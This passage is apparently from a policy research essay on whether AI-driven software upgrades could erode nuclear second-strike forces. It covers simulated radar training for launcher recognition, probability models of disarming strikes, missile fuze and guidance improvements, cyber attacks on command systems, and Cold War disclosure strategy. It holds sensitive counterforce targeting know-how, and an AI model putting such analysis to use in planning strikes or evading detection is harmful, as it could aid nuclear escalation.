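Early results made the method look better than it was. One team trained networks on simulated images from SAMPLE, a public set of paired simulated and real radar images, and identified almost 95% of the real ones correctly. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) explains that SAMPLE's makers had started from models of the same vehicles that the radar had imaged, and had shifted the real images to line up with the simulated ones. With slightly less help of this kind, accuracy fell to 66%.

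The French group then made the conditions more realistic. It took one ready-made model of each MSTAR vehicle from the internet, gave it generic materials and trained only on simulated images. Accuracy on the real MSTAR images was 75% in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024). It reached almost 88% in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025), which pooled the output of two simulators with different simplifications. The 2026 study got 87% from one simulator by varying the ground under the vehicles, and 78% when the simulation left out radar bounces between vehicle and ground. The simulator produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on a single gaming graphics card, and training each network took a few hours, so a rival would have nothing to observe.

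Networks trained on real MSTAR images score about 99%, but the 12-point gap may overstate how much worse simulated images are for training. The real training images were taken in the same field as the test images and often show the same individual vehicle, advantages the simulated images lack. Other conditions made the French group's task easier. The group set its simulator to copy the MSTAR radar and simulated views within three degrees of the test angle. Its network also had to choose among only ten vehicles, which is far easier than searching a country for launchers.

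Other methods use a few real images to generate more. *PriSAR* (2026) started with radar images of aircraft taken every ten degrees at a Chinese airport and generated images for the angles in between. *GeoDiff-SAR II* (2026) needs real images for training but can then produce new ones from a three-dimensional model alone.

Simulation therefore removes much of the warning on land, at least for a launcher that an analyst could model from its appearances in parades and photographs. But the owner still needs some real images to test the software. The French group could score its software only because someone had already taken airborne radar images of a real T-72. Testing takes far fewer images than training, and an intelligence service may already have enough.

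Submarines are different, because photographs don't show the machinery that makes most of their identifying sound. An engineer could estimate the sound of water flowing along a hull of known shape, but would have to guess at the sound of the machinery. An attacker that wants to recognise a particular submarine still has to listen to it, so collecting signatures is probably a better warning sign at sea than on land.

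### The most telling forms of collection

The ratings in the last column are judgements, since nobody has published a test of them.

| Activity | Can the target's owner see it? | Other explanations | Weight as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating signatures, or buying commercial images | Almost never | Ordinary research | None, because it goes unseen |
| Surveillance ship near a submarine base | Yes | Routine spying, seabed survey | Low, unless visits increase sharply |
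| Repeated radar imaging of garrisons from new angles | Sometimes, since a receiver on the ground can pick up the pulses | Watching for missile movements | Low to moderate |
| Radar flights over a full-size copy of a nuclear launcher at home | Perhaps, by satellite | Training pilots, testing camouflage | Moderate to high |
| Following missile submarines on patrol, one after another | Only if a crew hears the follower | Peacetime intelligence | High |

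The last activity is the most worrying because a navy that can follow every missile submarine on patrol is already performing the tracking step of the kill chain, regardless of any software upgrade.

Two kinds of change would strengthen the evidence in any row. One is trying to fill gaps, such as by recording launchers in snow or under netting after years of imaging them in the open in summer. Such images matter more for building a recogniser than for general monitoring of a rival's forces. The other is trying to cover every individual weapon, because an attempt to disarm a rival could fail if it missed even a few.

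### Denying and falsifying a signature

The most direct defence is to keep collectors away. China did this to the Impeccable for a day, at some risk of a collision, though the United States held that it had no legal right to do so. Owners can also leave collectors with misleading recordings, without confronting them. A submarine leaving port is usually faster and louder than it is on slow patrol, so a ship waiting outside the harbour may record sounds that the submarine won't make on patrol. A crew that knows a collector is nearby can also avoid running in its quietest mode.

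On land, an owner can keep launchers under cover when satellites pass and leave some fittings off until a crisis. The results from MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR suggest that this could work well against software with a narrow library. A vehicle imaged on only one kind of ground is hard to recognise on another, and one seen from unfamiliar angles tends to be misidentified. An owner could also fit metal corner reflectors, whose strong echoes would give a launcher bright points that no training image contains.

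The attacker can prepare for some of this. Camus, Houssay and colleagues randomly removed the brightest points from their training images so that the network wouldn't depend on them. Training on nine kinds of ground recovered most of the accuracy lost when the ground didn't match the training images. A disguise that defeats one network may not defeat another, and the defender doesn't know which network the attacker has.

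Fast simulation also helps the defender, who has the real vehicle and its exact drawings and doesn't need to guess its shape from parade photographs. The defender can train its own recognisers, test hundreds of simulated disguises in a few days, and build only those that fool most of the recognisers.

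## How much of a disarming capability could come from software alone?

Good target-recognition software improves only part of the kill chain. By installing new software on its existing equipment, a state could plausibly halve the number of mobile launchers that survive its attack. Eliminating the last few surviving weapons is much harder, because they survive mostly when warheads fail, when no sensor covers their location, or when they are on submarines at sea.

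### What software can change at each step

Besides finding targets, an attacker has to match weapons to them and deal with any missiles the victim still fires, so the table has more steps than the simple kill chain.

| Step | What new software can do with deployed equipment | What takes new equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Pick out fainter signals, search every recording, combine data from several sensors | Watching places and times that no sensor covers |
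| Identifying | Tell launchers from lorries more reliably | Sharper sensors, or another type of sensor that exposes decoys |
| Tracking | Cut the delay between an image and a position, predict routes | More frequent images or a continuous watch |
| Planning | Match weapons to targets within minutes, replace missiles that fail at launch | More warheads, if there are too few |
| Aiming | Correct errors that the guidance instruments repeat on every flight | Better instruments, or warheads that receive updates in flight |
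| Destroying | Little, unless the fuze can already vary the height of the explosion | More powerful or more numerous warheads |
| Preventing retaliation | Disrupt command networks, help existing defences tell warheads from decoys | Interceptors, and the radars or satellites that guide them |

The gains in the first three rows stop at the collection limit. Planning gets less attention, although it may offer a cheap gain. When a missile fails at launch, its owner usually knows at once, and software that quickly assigns a spare to the same target makes up for most of these failures without any new weapons. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) already included an attack with "reprogramming for reliability".

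An attacker also needs enough weapons within range, as Kallenborn pointed out. Pimpale estimates that a missile from a submarine near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need 15 minutes or more to judge a warning and order a reply. Moving a submarine closer takes no new equipment, and a rival that can't find the submarine won't notice the move.

### Sixty launchers

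As an illustration, suppose a rival has 60 mobile launchers, all out on the roads, and the attacker fires one warhead at each launcher it is tracking. If finding (including identifying), tracking and destroying a launcher each work 90% of the time, independently, the attacker has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 probability of destroying any given launcher. On average, 60 × (1 − 0.729) ≈ 16 launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.729^60, or less than one in 100 million.

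| Case | Finding | Tracking | Destroying | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 16 | Almost zero |
| After the software upgrade | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 8 | 0.02% |
| Perfect finding and tracking | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Software upgrade and two warheads per launcher | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 3 | 5% |
| Perfect finding and tracking, two warheads per launcher | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 55% |

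The upgrade halves the number of survivors, but even perfect finding and tracking would remove only two more. For a 50% chance of leaving no survivors, each of the three steps would have to work about 99.6% of the time.

Assigning a second warhead to each launcher does more than perfect information, and a state with spare warheads can do it without new equipment. The second warhead helps only if the two fail for unrelated reasons. If the first misses because the launcher has driven away, the second will miss too. Planning software could also improve the last step. Suppose half of the 10% failure rate came from launch failures that a spare missile could cover. With perfect finding and tracking, three launchers would then survive instead of six, and the chance of no survivors would rise to about 5%.

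The attacker can wait for a better-than-average day to strike. Kallenborn argued that AI needs to open only a brief "window of opportunity". Suppose the attacker knows that the rival has exactly 60 launchers and checks once a day whether it has found and is tracking all of them. Before the upgrade, it would succeed in this on about one day in 310,000. After the upgrade, it would do so on about one day in 11, and then only failures in the last step could prevent a successful strike. This increase is the largest effect of software in the example.

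A disarming capability from software alone depends on generous assumptions. The attacker has to know exactly how many launchers its rival has, and since New START expired, nobody outside Russia has a declared count of Russian launchers. If the rival has 60 launchers and one of the 60 vehicles the attacker tracks is a convincing decoy, the attacker is not tracking one real launcher. The launchers the attacker fails to find must also change from day to day, but one in a good tunnel may stay hidden for months. A launcher that is being tracked when the attacker fires can still move away before the warhead lands.

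### When failures come together

The assumption of independence matters more than any single number in the table. With perfect finding and tracking and a warhead that works 90% of the time, six launchers survive on average. Suppose the 90% is an average of two equally likely situations. In one, the attacker's weapons work as designed and destroy 99% of their targets, and in the other, a shared fault cuts this to 81%. Six launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.2% to about 27%. When the fault occurs, about 11 survive on average.

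Correlated failures therefore make a disarming strike more of a gamble. A reckless leader might prefer those odds to the odds under independent failures, but would not know beforehand which half applied.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimates for silos show how large shared errors can be. The office calculated that if Soviet missiles became accurate to about 600 feet, two warheads per silo could destroy over 90% of American ICBMs, leaving about 100. It also estimated a 5% chance that the attack would destroy only 75%, leaving 250. If each silo's fate were independent, chance would normally shift the total by only about ten silos either way. The wide range must therefore come from uncertainties that affect every silo at once, and the office names missile reliability, accuracy, explosive power and silo strength.

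Search software is another shared source of error. If one recogniser looks for all 60 launchers, one new kind of netting could hide all 60. The software might have this weakness even if it scores 99% in tests on launchers whose positions its owner already knows.

Launchers are easier to destroy when they are in garrison. Suppose the 60 launchers sit in six garrisons of ten, at known locations, and each warhead that works destroys a whole garrison. Twelve warheads, two for each garrison, would then have about a 94% chance of destroying all 60. AI adds almost nothing here, because the attacker already knows where the launchers are. Pimpale therefore thinks that a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind, since the only weapons in unknown locations would be a few submarines at sea.

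Most states would keep some launchers on patrol if they feared such an attack. If a quarter of the 60 were out, the attacker would have to find 15. With one warhead for each launcher it tracks, its chance of destroying all 15 would be about 1% before the software upgrade and 11% after. The same upgrade helps the attacker far more against a force that stays mostly at its bases than against a dispersed one.

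### Better aim for existing missiles

States have already raised the power of deployed missiles without any change that a satellite could see. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo depends on two distances. The lethal radius R is the greatest distance from the silo at which the explosion still destroys it. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. If the warhead arrives and explodes, the standard approximation is

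P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When a warhead's lethal radius (R) equals its circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of warheads land, it has a 50% chance of destroying its target. Halving the CEP raises that chance to about 94%. Achieving the same increase without improving accuracy would require eight times the yield, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield.

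In 1978, the International Institute for Strategic Studies' *New Technology and Deterrence* put the CEP of the American Minuteman III missile at 600 to 800 feet, or about 180 to 240 metres. It reported that software improvements to the guidance system, then going into every Minuteman III, would reduce this. It estimated that a warhead with a 700-foot CEP had a 45 to 60% chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. For a new warhead with a 500-foot CEP and about twice the power, the chance was up to 90%.

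Better accuracy alone would have raised the chance to between about 69% and 83%, according to the formula. Most of the gain therefore came from guidance, though the institute gave no figure for software's share. A rival would have seen neither the new warheads nor the new code.

Even so, Minuteman could not disarm the Soviet Union. By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 ICBM warheads, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The SALT II data base listed 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers in November 1978, so there were fewer than two American warheads for each. The Congressional Budget Office judged that the existing Minuteman force could destroy no more than about 40 to 60% of Soviet ICBMs, even in a first strike. Minuteman also could not threaten Soviet submarines at sea.

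Software's ability to improve guidance is also limited, because it can correct errors that an instrument repeats on every flight but not errors that vary randomly. The International Institute for Strategic Studies thought the limit for purely inertial guidance, in which the missile relies on its own measurements of its motion, was probably about 200 feet (60 metres). It expected a new instrument, designed for the larger MX missile, to achieve that accuracy.

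Software and hardware played the same roles in a later change to Minuteman III. The Air Force replaced the guidance electronics but kept the 1960s measuring unit, and the first six test flights were less accurate than before. According to StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2008), a weak source, the Air Force said that a software change had fixed the problem. If so, the code recovered accuracy lost with the new hardware. The Air Force had proposed a new measuring unit for $2.8 billion to make the missile more accurate than before, but GAO, the congressional auditing agency, considered the need for it unclear.

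### The burst-height fuze

The best-known hidden upgrade in the American arsenal is a new fuze for the W76-1, a 100-kiloton warhead on US submarine-launched missiles. The fuze, described in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017), improved neither the missile's accuracy nor the warhead's yield.

A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within a dome-shaped space over it, either on the ground nearby or in the air above. The old fuze worked at a fixed height, so a warhead on a slightly long path could fly through the dome and explode beyond it. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude at 60 to 80 kilometres. If the warhead is higher than planned, it will land long, so the fuze sets it to explode earlier, inside the dome. Planners also move the aim point slightly beyond the silo, which turns many undershoots into overshoots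 that the fuze can correct.

Kristensen and colleagues assumed a CEP of about 100 metres, roughly equal to the lethal radius against a silo that can withstand 10,000 psi. A warhead with the old fuze therefore had about a 50% chance of destroying the silo. They estimated an 86% chance with the new fuze, about the same as three old warheads together. Against targets built for 2,000 psi, the new fuze raised the chance from 83% to 99%. They counted 136 Russian silo-based missiles. If two warheads were aimed at each, about 34 missiles would survive an attack with the old fuze and about three would survive one with the new fuze, assuming that all the silos can withstand 10,000 psi, every warhead arrives and the outcomes are independent. The attack would use 272 of the 506 W76-1 warheads then on submarines.

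The fuze is hardware, including a radar, firing electronics and a battery in the tip of the warhead. Code alone could not have produced the improvement, because the old fuze could not vary the height of detonation. But the gain came from using information better, and the submarine and missile looked the same from outside. Kristensen and colleagues quote a source describing the 1980s original, on the larger W88 warhead, as "an early and sophisticated use of artificial intelligence in a weapon". A state whose fuzes can already vary the height might improve them further with code alone.

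Six Russian specialists responded in the Russian International Affairs Council's *U.S. Nuclear Warheads' Scary Modernization*, and most thought the analysis overstated the danger. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, said the method was about 20 years old and that Russia was most likely adopting it too. He thought the United States would not use the W76, a light warhead, against silos because it has more powerful warheads for that.

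American statements count against Dvorkin on this last point. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze*, an admiral in charge of the Navy's missiles said in 1997 that a modified fuze could allow the Mk4, the re-entry body that carries the W76, to meet the missile's original "hard target requirement". The agency that builds American warheads denies that the refurbished weapon has any new military capability. But Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) found that the Pentagon had credited the fuze in budget documents with adding "an efficient hard target kill capability".

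Alexey Arbatov, an arms-control scholar, accepted that the fuze works but doubted that it worried Moscow, because Russia was putting new ten-warhead Sarmat missiles into the same vulnerable silos. Russia has kept to that plan despite long delays. In May 2026 it announced the first known successful Sarmat flight since April 2022, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). The plan is decent evidence about Russian priorities, but it doesn't show that the silos would survive, since Moscow may expect to fire the missiles before American warheads land.

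The most important objection here is Alexander Yermakov's, that Russia would keep its submarines and mobile launchers even if the estimates are right. Kristensen and colleagues had suggested that 125 warheads could set fire to some 8,000 square miles (about 20,700 square kilometres) of forest where launchers might hide. Yermakov replied that the crews could fire within minutes. A single launcher that can drive at 40 km/h in any direction could also be anywhere within an area of roughly that size two hours after its last sighting. An attacker without recent sightings would therefore run out of warheads quickly, even with a large arsenal.

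Two of the six were more worried. Dmitry Stefanovich thought that needing fewer warheads for silos would leave more for the rest of a surprise attack. Alexander Antonov wanted four missile submarines at sea and a quarter of the mobile launchers on patrol at all times. Kristensen and colleagues reached the same conclusion as Stefanovich, but China's new silos have since reduced the surplus of warheads. Responsible Statecraft argues that the fuze also lets the United States attack the more than 300 silos China has been building since about 2020. Attacking 300 silos with two warheads each would take 600 warheads. With the 272 for Russia, that is nearly all of the roughly 890 that American submarines carried in 2017.

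### Attacking the command system

An attack on a rival's command networks needs less visible equipment than any other route to a disarming strike. The attacker would try to delay or falsify warnings, slow the rival's decisions, or stop launch orders from reaching the rival's forces. It could prepare all this with software, and the only physical trace might be inside the rival's computers.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, argues that command systems have so many duplicate people and channels that a strike on them would gain an attacker only minutes or hours. That time could matter a great deal for silos, if leaders have only 10 or 15 minutes to act. It matters much less for submarines and dispersed launchers, which can wait. Pimpale considers it unlikely that anyone could hack warning systems outright, but he thinks AI models that can find security flaws,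 such as Anthropic's Mythos, could help an attacker confuse or delay them, or reduce confidence in their reports.

A delay could give the attacker time to search again. In the example of 60 dispersed launchers, suppose the command system stays paralysed long enough for a second round of finding, tracking and firing at the same odds. Before the software upgrade, 16 launchers survive the first round and about four survive both. After the upgrade, about one survives both, and the chance that none survives is about 33%. This is the best result that software alone produces in the example, and it requires no new sensors and only a modest number of extra warheads. It assumes that launchers missed in the first round are no harder to find in the second, which is probably wrong.

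The attacker would have less reason for confidence in the cyber part of the attack than in any other. It can't rehearse on the real network without risking discovery. A routine update may close the flaw it depends on, and the attacker may be unable to confirm that it has blocked an order until missiles fail to appear. Some states may have automatic systems or local commanders who can act without the capital. Stefanovich thought that pressure on Russia's silos could lead Moscow to hand launch authority to lower levels. A government that suddenly loses contact with its forces may also conclude that an attack has begun and fire whatever it can still reach.

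### Will second-strike forces survive?

Lieber and Press's claim that better accuracy undermines hardened silos fits the Minuteman and fuze cases, where the gains came from changes inside existing missiles, some in code and more in hardware. According to Pimpale, they also found that accurate missiles could use small warheads with little fallout, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. By the formula, a warhead that lands ten times closer can be a thousand times less powerful for the same effect. But precision of a few metres is well beyond the inertial limit estimated in 1978, so software could not provide it without new guidance equipment. Lieber and Press's claim about hiding depends mostly on more and better sensors, with software to exploit them.

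Pimpale's scenario relies even more on hardware. Besides the new satellites and drones that would find the weapons, it needs up to about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survive. He expects AI to make this affordable by cutting the cost of military equipment about tenfold. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to achieve this breakout.

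Missile defence could reduce a small number of surviving missiles to none, and software could make the equipment a state has already deployed more effective. Pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors that each succeed 55% of the time. If 16 single-warhead missiles survived a first strike, the interceptors, shared among them, would stop all 16 about 13% of the time. If better search software had cut the survivors to eight, the chance of stopping them all would be about 90%.

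Decoys would change this calculation. If each of the eight missiles released nine decoys that the defence couldn't tell from warheads, the 44 interceptors would face 80 objects, and five or six warheads would probably get through. Better software for telling them apart would help only if the radars recorded a difference. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that interceptors in orbit probably wouldn't do much better. It calculates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile during launch, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth.

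Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said that AI could help find submarines by combining sonar with sensors that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and with satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake. But he was sceptical, because he thought that making even part of the ocean transparent would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and that current drones have little endurance. Some sensors would also have to sit in waters that the rival controls. The gain would therefore come partly from software, but it would also need a great deal of new hardware.

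He accepts that submarines can be vulnerable for a time. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the boats were loud and partly because they had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. Software can't recreate that geography. Russian and Chinese missile submarines now generally operate closer to home, where their owners can protect them with underwater sensors.

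Other writers put more weight on what defenders can do. Kallenborn takes the threat from AI seriously but suggests countering it with decoys, including underwater drones that imitate a submarine's sound. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes a similar point about camouflage and dummy vehicles, and it considers a disarming strike by counterforce alone unlikely. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Many of these defences work equally well against software upgrades and new satellites, and they are cheap compared with what they protect. But they take time to build, and defenders have no reason to start in response to a software upgrade they haven't noticed.

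In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, argued that networks of sensors and AI analysis would expose mobile missiles, and perhaps submarines, within 20 or 25 years. She expected the main nuclear powers to become vulnerable at about the same time, because they are all competing for the same technology. Her forecast depends on both visible hardware, such as commercial satellites that observe a place several times a day, and invisible software that finds launcher positions in their pictures. She was more tentative about submarines, and the possible breakthrough she had in mind there was quantum sensing, which is new hardware.

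These writers mostly discuss the United States, Russia and China, but software could do more damage to a smaller nuclear power. Suppose a state has ten dispersed launchers and no missile submarines, and the attacker can fire two warheads at each launcher. With the figures from the earlier example, the software upgrade would raise the attacker's chance of destroying all ten from about 11% to about 60%. If the state doubled its force to 20 launchers, the attacker's chance of destroying them all would fall to about 36%.

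## Would a state reveal or hide such an upgrade?

Whether a rival notices a software upgrade depends partly on what the owner discloses. An advantage that nobody knows about can't deter anyone or win a concession, so a state has some reason to reveal it. But announcing the upgrade gives the rival a reason to look for a countermeasure, while keeping it secret preserves its full benefit for a war.

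Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied this choice for what they call clandestine capabilities. Unlike a new tank, such a capability may stop working once the enemy learns about it, usually because it exploits a weakness that the enemy can repair. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, gave the example of alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea learned which flaws these attacks used, it could fix them.

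A state could announce the capability without explaining it, but the two political scientists expect a rival would seldom believe the announcement. They compare this situation to *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general dismisses news of a secret Soviet doomsday machine as a trick.

Earlier writers mostly expected states to keep such capabilities secret, but Green and Long think the choice depends on the circumstances. In a major war, a state uses the capability. In a crisis, revealing it may frighten an opponent into backing down, but the opponent can then repair the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later, as Long said in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an *International Security* podcast episode about their article. Disclosure is most useful in a long peacetime competition, when it can change what a rival decides to build.

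Even then, they expect a state to reveal a capability only if the state has another way of doing the same job, so that losing the capability would do it little harm, and if its rival would be slow to respond or unable to.

Two cases from the 1980s illustrate the extremes of secrecy and disclosure. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. Soviet engineers could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so Washington had a strong reason to keep it secret. But after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying. Disclosure risked less in this case because the ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and the Soviet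 air-defence force was likely to resist an expensive change to its communications.

### Hiding and then advertising the submarine hunt

Green and Long's main case is the American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. The US Navy sent attack submarines to follow them through entire patrols without being heard, as USS Batfish did according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep*. Even top-secret Navy documents did not mention such operations until the late 1970s, according to the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse, Part I*.

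Both conditions favoured secrecy in the 1960s. Tracking Soviet submarines gave Washington a warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly get any other way, and American officials expected the Soviet Navy to correct the problem quickly if it found out. John Walker's spying revealed the tracking anyway. The Soviet Navy then built longer-range missiles and kept its missile submarines closer to home, where it could protect them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that this suited a long-standing Soviet preference for defence, so Walker's spying may not fully explain the change.

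The secrecy had limits even before then. Time's *Russia*, a Cold War press report, describes American crews chasing Soviet submarines to give them "a healthy respect" for the Navy's abilities. A Soviet crew chased this way knew that the Americans could find it, though not necessarily how.

In the 1980s, American officials became much more open. In 1985 John Lehman, the Navy secretary, declared that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war", according to the Submarine Force Museum. Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's senior officer, published a similar plan in January 1986. By then, Long said, Washington was confident that the Soviet Union would have great difficulty building quiet submarines. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American military and industrial power and show them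 that it was too high to climb.

Long thinks this was fairly effective, but the evidence is mixed. In *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, a 1986 review for the US Navy of official statements from 1970 to 1985, Perse concluded that Moscow had long had strong reasons to expect attacks on its missile submarines, so Watkins's article probably did not surprise it. The openness may still have taught Moscow something about American abilities, since it could expect an attack without knowing whether the attack would succeed.

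The Soviets also proved able to build quieter submarines. By 1989 a congressional report was warning that new Soviet submarines were quiet enough to be a major technological challenge, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stealthy Soviet Subs Have US Detection Experts Scurrying*. The first Akula was launched before Lehman and Watkins spoke, so their statements didn't cause the quieting, but they didn't discourage it either. A state deciding whether to reveal a capability has to guess how well its rival can respond, and the Americans seem to have underestimated the Soviets.

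Most states conceal or exaggerate their strength, so the historical record from which such cases come is uneven and probably unrepresentative, according to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024). The record omits the capabilities that states hid most successfully.

### Selective disclosure

*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) treats disclosure as a way to steer a rival's spending. The United States openly developed the B-1, a bomber meant to fly under Soviet radar. The Soviet Union already spent about 15% of its military budget on air defence, and American strategists expected the bomber to encourage it to spend more. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, claimed in 1987 that America's ability to enter Soviet airspace had cost Moscow the equivalent of more than $120 billion. The Soviet Union had been spending heavily on air defence since 1945, so it is hard to know how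 much any one bomber added.

The United States developed two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, in secret and revealed them when the Soviet Union had no easy way to counter them, according to Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* in War on the Rocks. Green and Long describe an apparent deception about stealth. After French intelligence obtained a dossier on the Western technology the KGB was trying to steal, the Americans allegedly fed the KGB false details about stealth. Soviet officials could tell that the technology worked without learning enough to defeat it. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering it.

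Holmes, who teaches at the US Naval War College, recommends more generally that a state show what its forces can do while withholding the technical data. He also warns that crews may use a weapon badly if secrecy keeps them from practising with it. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early French machine gun. The army developed it so secretly in the 1860s that it had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun made little difference in the war with Prussia. Search software could have the same problem, since its operators need experience to know when to trust an alert.

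Some disclosures have little to do with strategy. Mahnken notes that officials who buy weapons have an incentive to publicise good results to protect their funding. This may be why the US Navy advertised a sevenfold improvement from its A-RCI sonar upgrade. The Pentagon's testers also published the system's shortcomings. A foreign reader could therefore learn that American sonar was improving, and roughly where it still performed poorly, but not which sounds the software was designed to detect.

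### Would the owner of new software reveal it?

None of these Cold War cases is a pure software upgrade, so applying their lessons to software requires inference. Three features of software affect whether a state would reveal or hide an upgrade, and they don't all favor the same choice.

Software is quick to replace, which gives a state a reason to reveal an upgrade. A state with another version nearly ready loses less if its rival defeats the current one, and Mahnken likewise thinks a state that can move quickly to the next step can reveal more. But if the rival moves its launchers into tunnels, no new version can overcome the limit on what sensors can collect.

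Software is also easy to copy, which favours secrecy. David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, answered Green and Long by raising the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states. This risk is probably greater for software than for submarines, because a thief who copies the program and its data has most of what the owner has. Even without a theft, other governments would learn from an announcement that the method works and is worth pursuing. A rival that stole a recogniser could also test disguises for its launchers against the network that is looking for them. Long points out that an owner who knows about an intrusion can plant false data, so a thief can't fully trust what it has taken.

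Finally, a rival can often defeat software once it knows how the software works. How strongly this favours secrecy depends on what the rival would have to change. The entries in the table are judgements.

| Upgrade | Likely countermeasure | Time needed | Better choice for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that disrupts command networks | Close the flaw | Days to months | Hide |
| Better recognition of mobile launchers | Netting, reflectors, decoys | Weeks to months | Hide |
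| Merging images from several satellite owners | Move more often, build shelters | Days for movement, years for shelters | Usually hide |
| Better sonar processing | Patrol more slowly, build quieter submarines | Immediate for speed, many years for new submarines | Hide the method, perhaps reveal the result |
| More accurate missile guidance | Harden silos, rely more on mobile missiles | Years | Can reveal |

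Mahnken might disagree about the third row. He suggests that the United States could reveal an ability to connect weapons and sensors in unexpected ways, to make a rival wonder what else was hidden. That could work against a conventional force, but if the target were a nuclear force, the rival could respond by moving its launchers out of their vulnerable garrisons.

Whether a state reveals such an upgrade depends as much on its aim as on the technology. A government that wants to deter has some reason to hint at a better search system, while one preparing a disarming strike has a strong reason to say nothing. A rival would observe the same silence if there were no upgrade at all.

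### Why a boast is hard to believe

A state without an upgrade can easily claim to have one. Hardware is harder to fake, though not impossible. According to Mahnken, the Soviet Air Force flew its few M-4 Bison bombers past spectators in 1955 in a way that made the fleet look much larger. A state can't display an algorithm this way. Holmes recalls a similar problem at sea, where Soviet warships covered in missiles and antennas looked more impressive than American ones that carried better missiles inside the hull.

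A state could prove such an upgrade most convincingly by telling a rival where the rival's own launchers had been on a particular day. But the rival might suspect a spy rather than software, and a list of 20 correct positions would not show that the state could find the other launchers. The disclosure would also warn the rival to change its habits.

Mahnken suggests that a state could also hint at a breakthrough it doesn't have, including one in hiding its own forces or finding a rival's. If governments do this often, rivals will have even less reason to believe a true claim. They may also take a false one seriously and prepare for it.

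### When a rival underestimates the upgrade

A rival that doesn't know about an upgrade may take risks it would otherwise avoid. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how hidden strength can lead to war even between sensible governments. War harms both sides, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it if one side has private knowledge of its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it.

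Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. If both think the odds are even, each expects to get 40 from a war (50 − 10), so both would prefer any settlement that gives each side between 40 and 60. Now one side secretly installs an upgrade that raises its chance of winning to 75%. It now expects 65 from a war and won't settle for less, but its rival still believes the odds are even and won't concede more than 60. They may fight even though both would have preferred a 70–30 split had the rival known the true odds. Announcing the upgrade doesn't solve the problem, because a bluffing state would make the same announcement, and proving the upgrade exists could help the rival counter it.

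Nuclear retaliation would make a war cost far more than 10, so almost any settlement would be better than fighting. The danger grows if a state comes to believe that its upgrade could prevent most of the retaliation. It would then expect war to cost it less, while its rival would still assume that nobody would dare to attack.

Uncertainty can't fully explain war, however. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), a response to Fearon, points out that the conditions he blames for war must also exist between states that don't fight. Hidden upgrades may therefore make war more likely without making it possible to predict which crisis will end in war.

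### When a rival fears an upgrade that may not exist

A rival can also overestimate what it can't see. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, modelled how this could lead to a preventive war, one that a state starts to stop an opponent from becoming stronger. Suppose a state is considering a military investment that would shift power sharply in its favour once finished. A rival that can see the investment can attack before it is finished, so the state doesn't invest and there is no war. If the rival can't see the investment, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence, sometimes against a state that has built nothing.

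Suppose the rival would lose 20 units by attacking, which would certainly stop the upgrade, and 100 units by facing a completed upgrade. The rival would do better to attack whenever it thought the chance of an upgrade was above 20%. If it couldn't observe the programme, it might struggle to say whether the chance was 5% or 40%.

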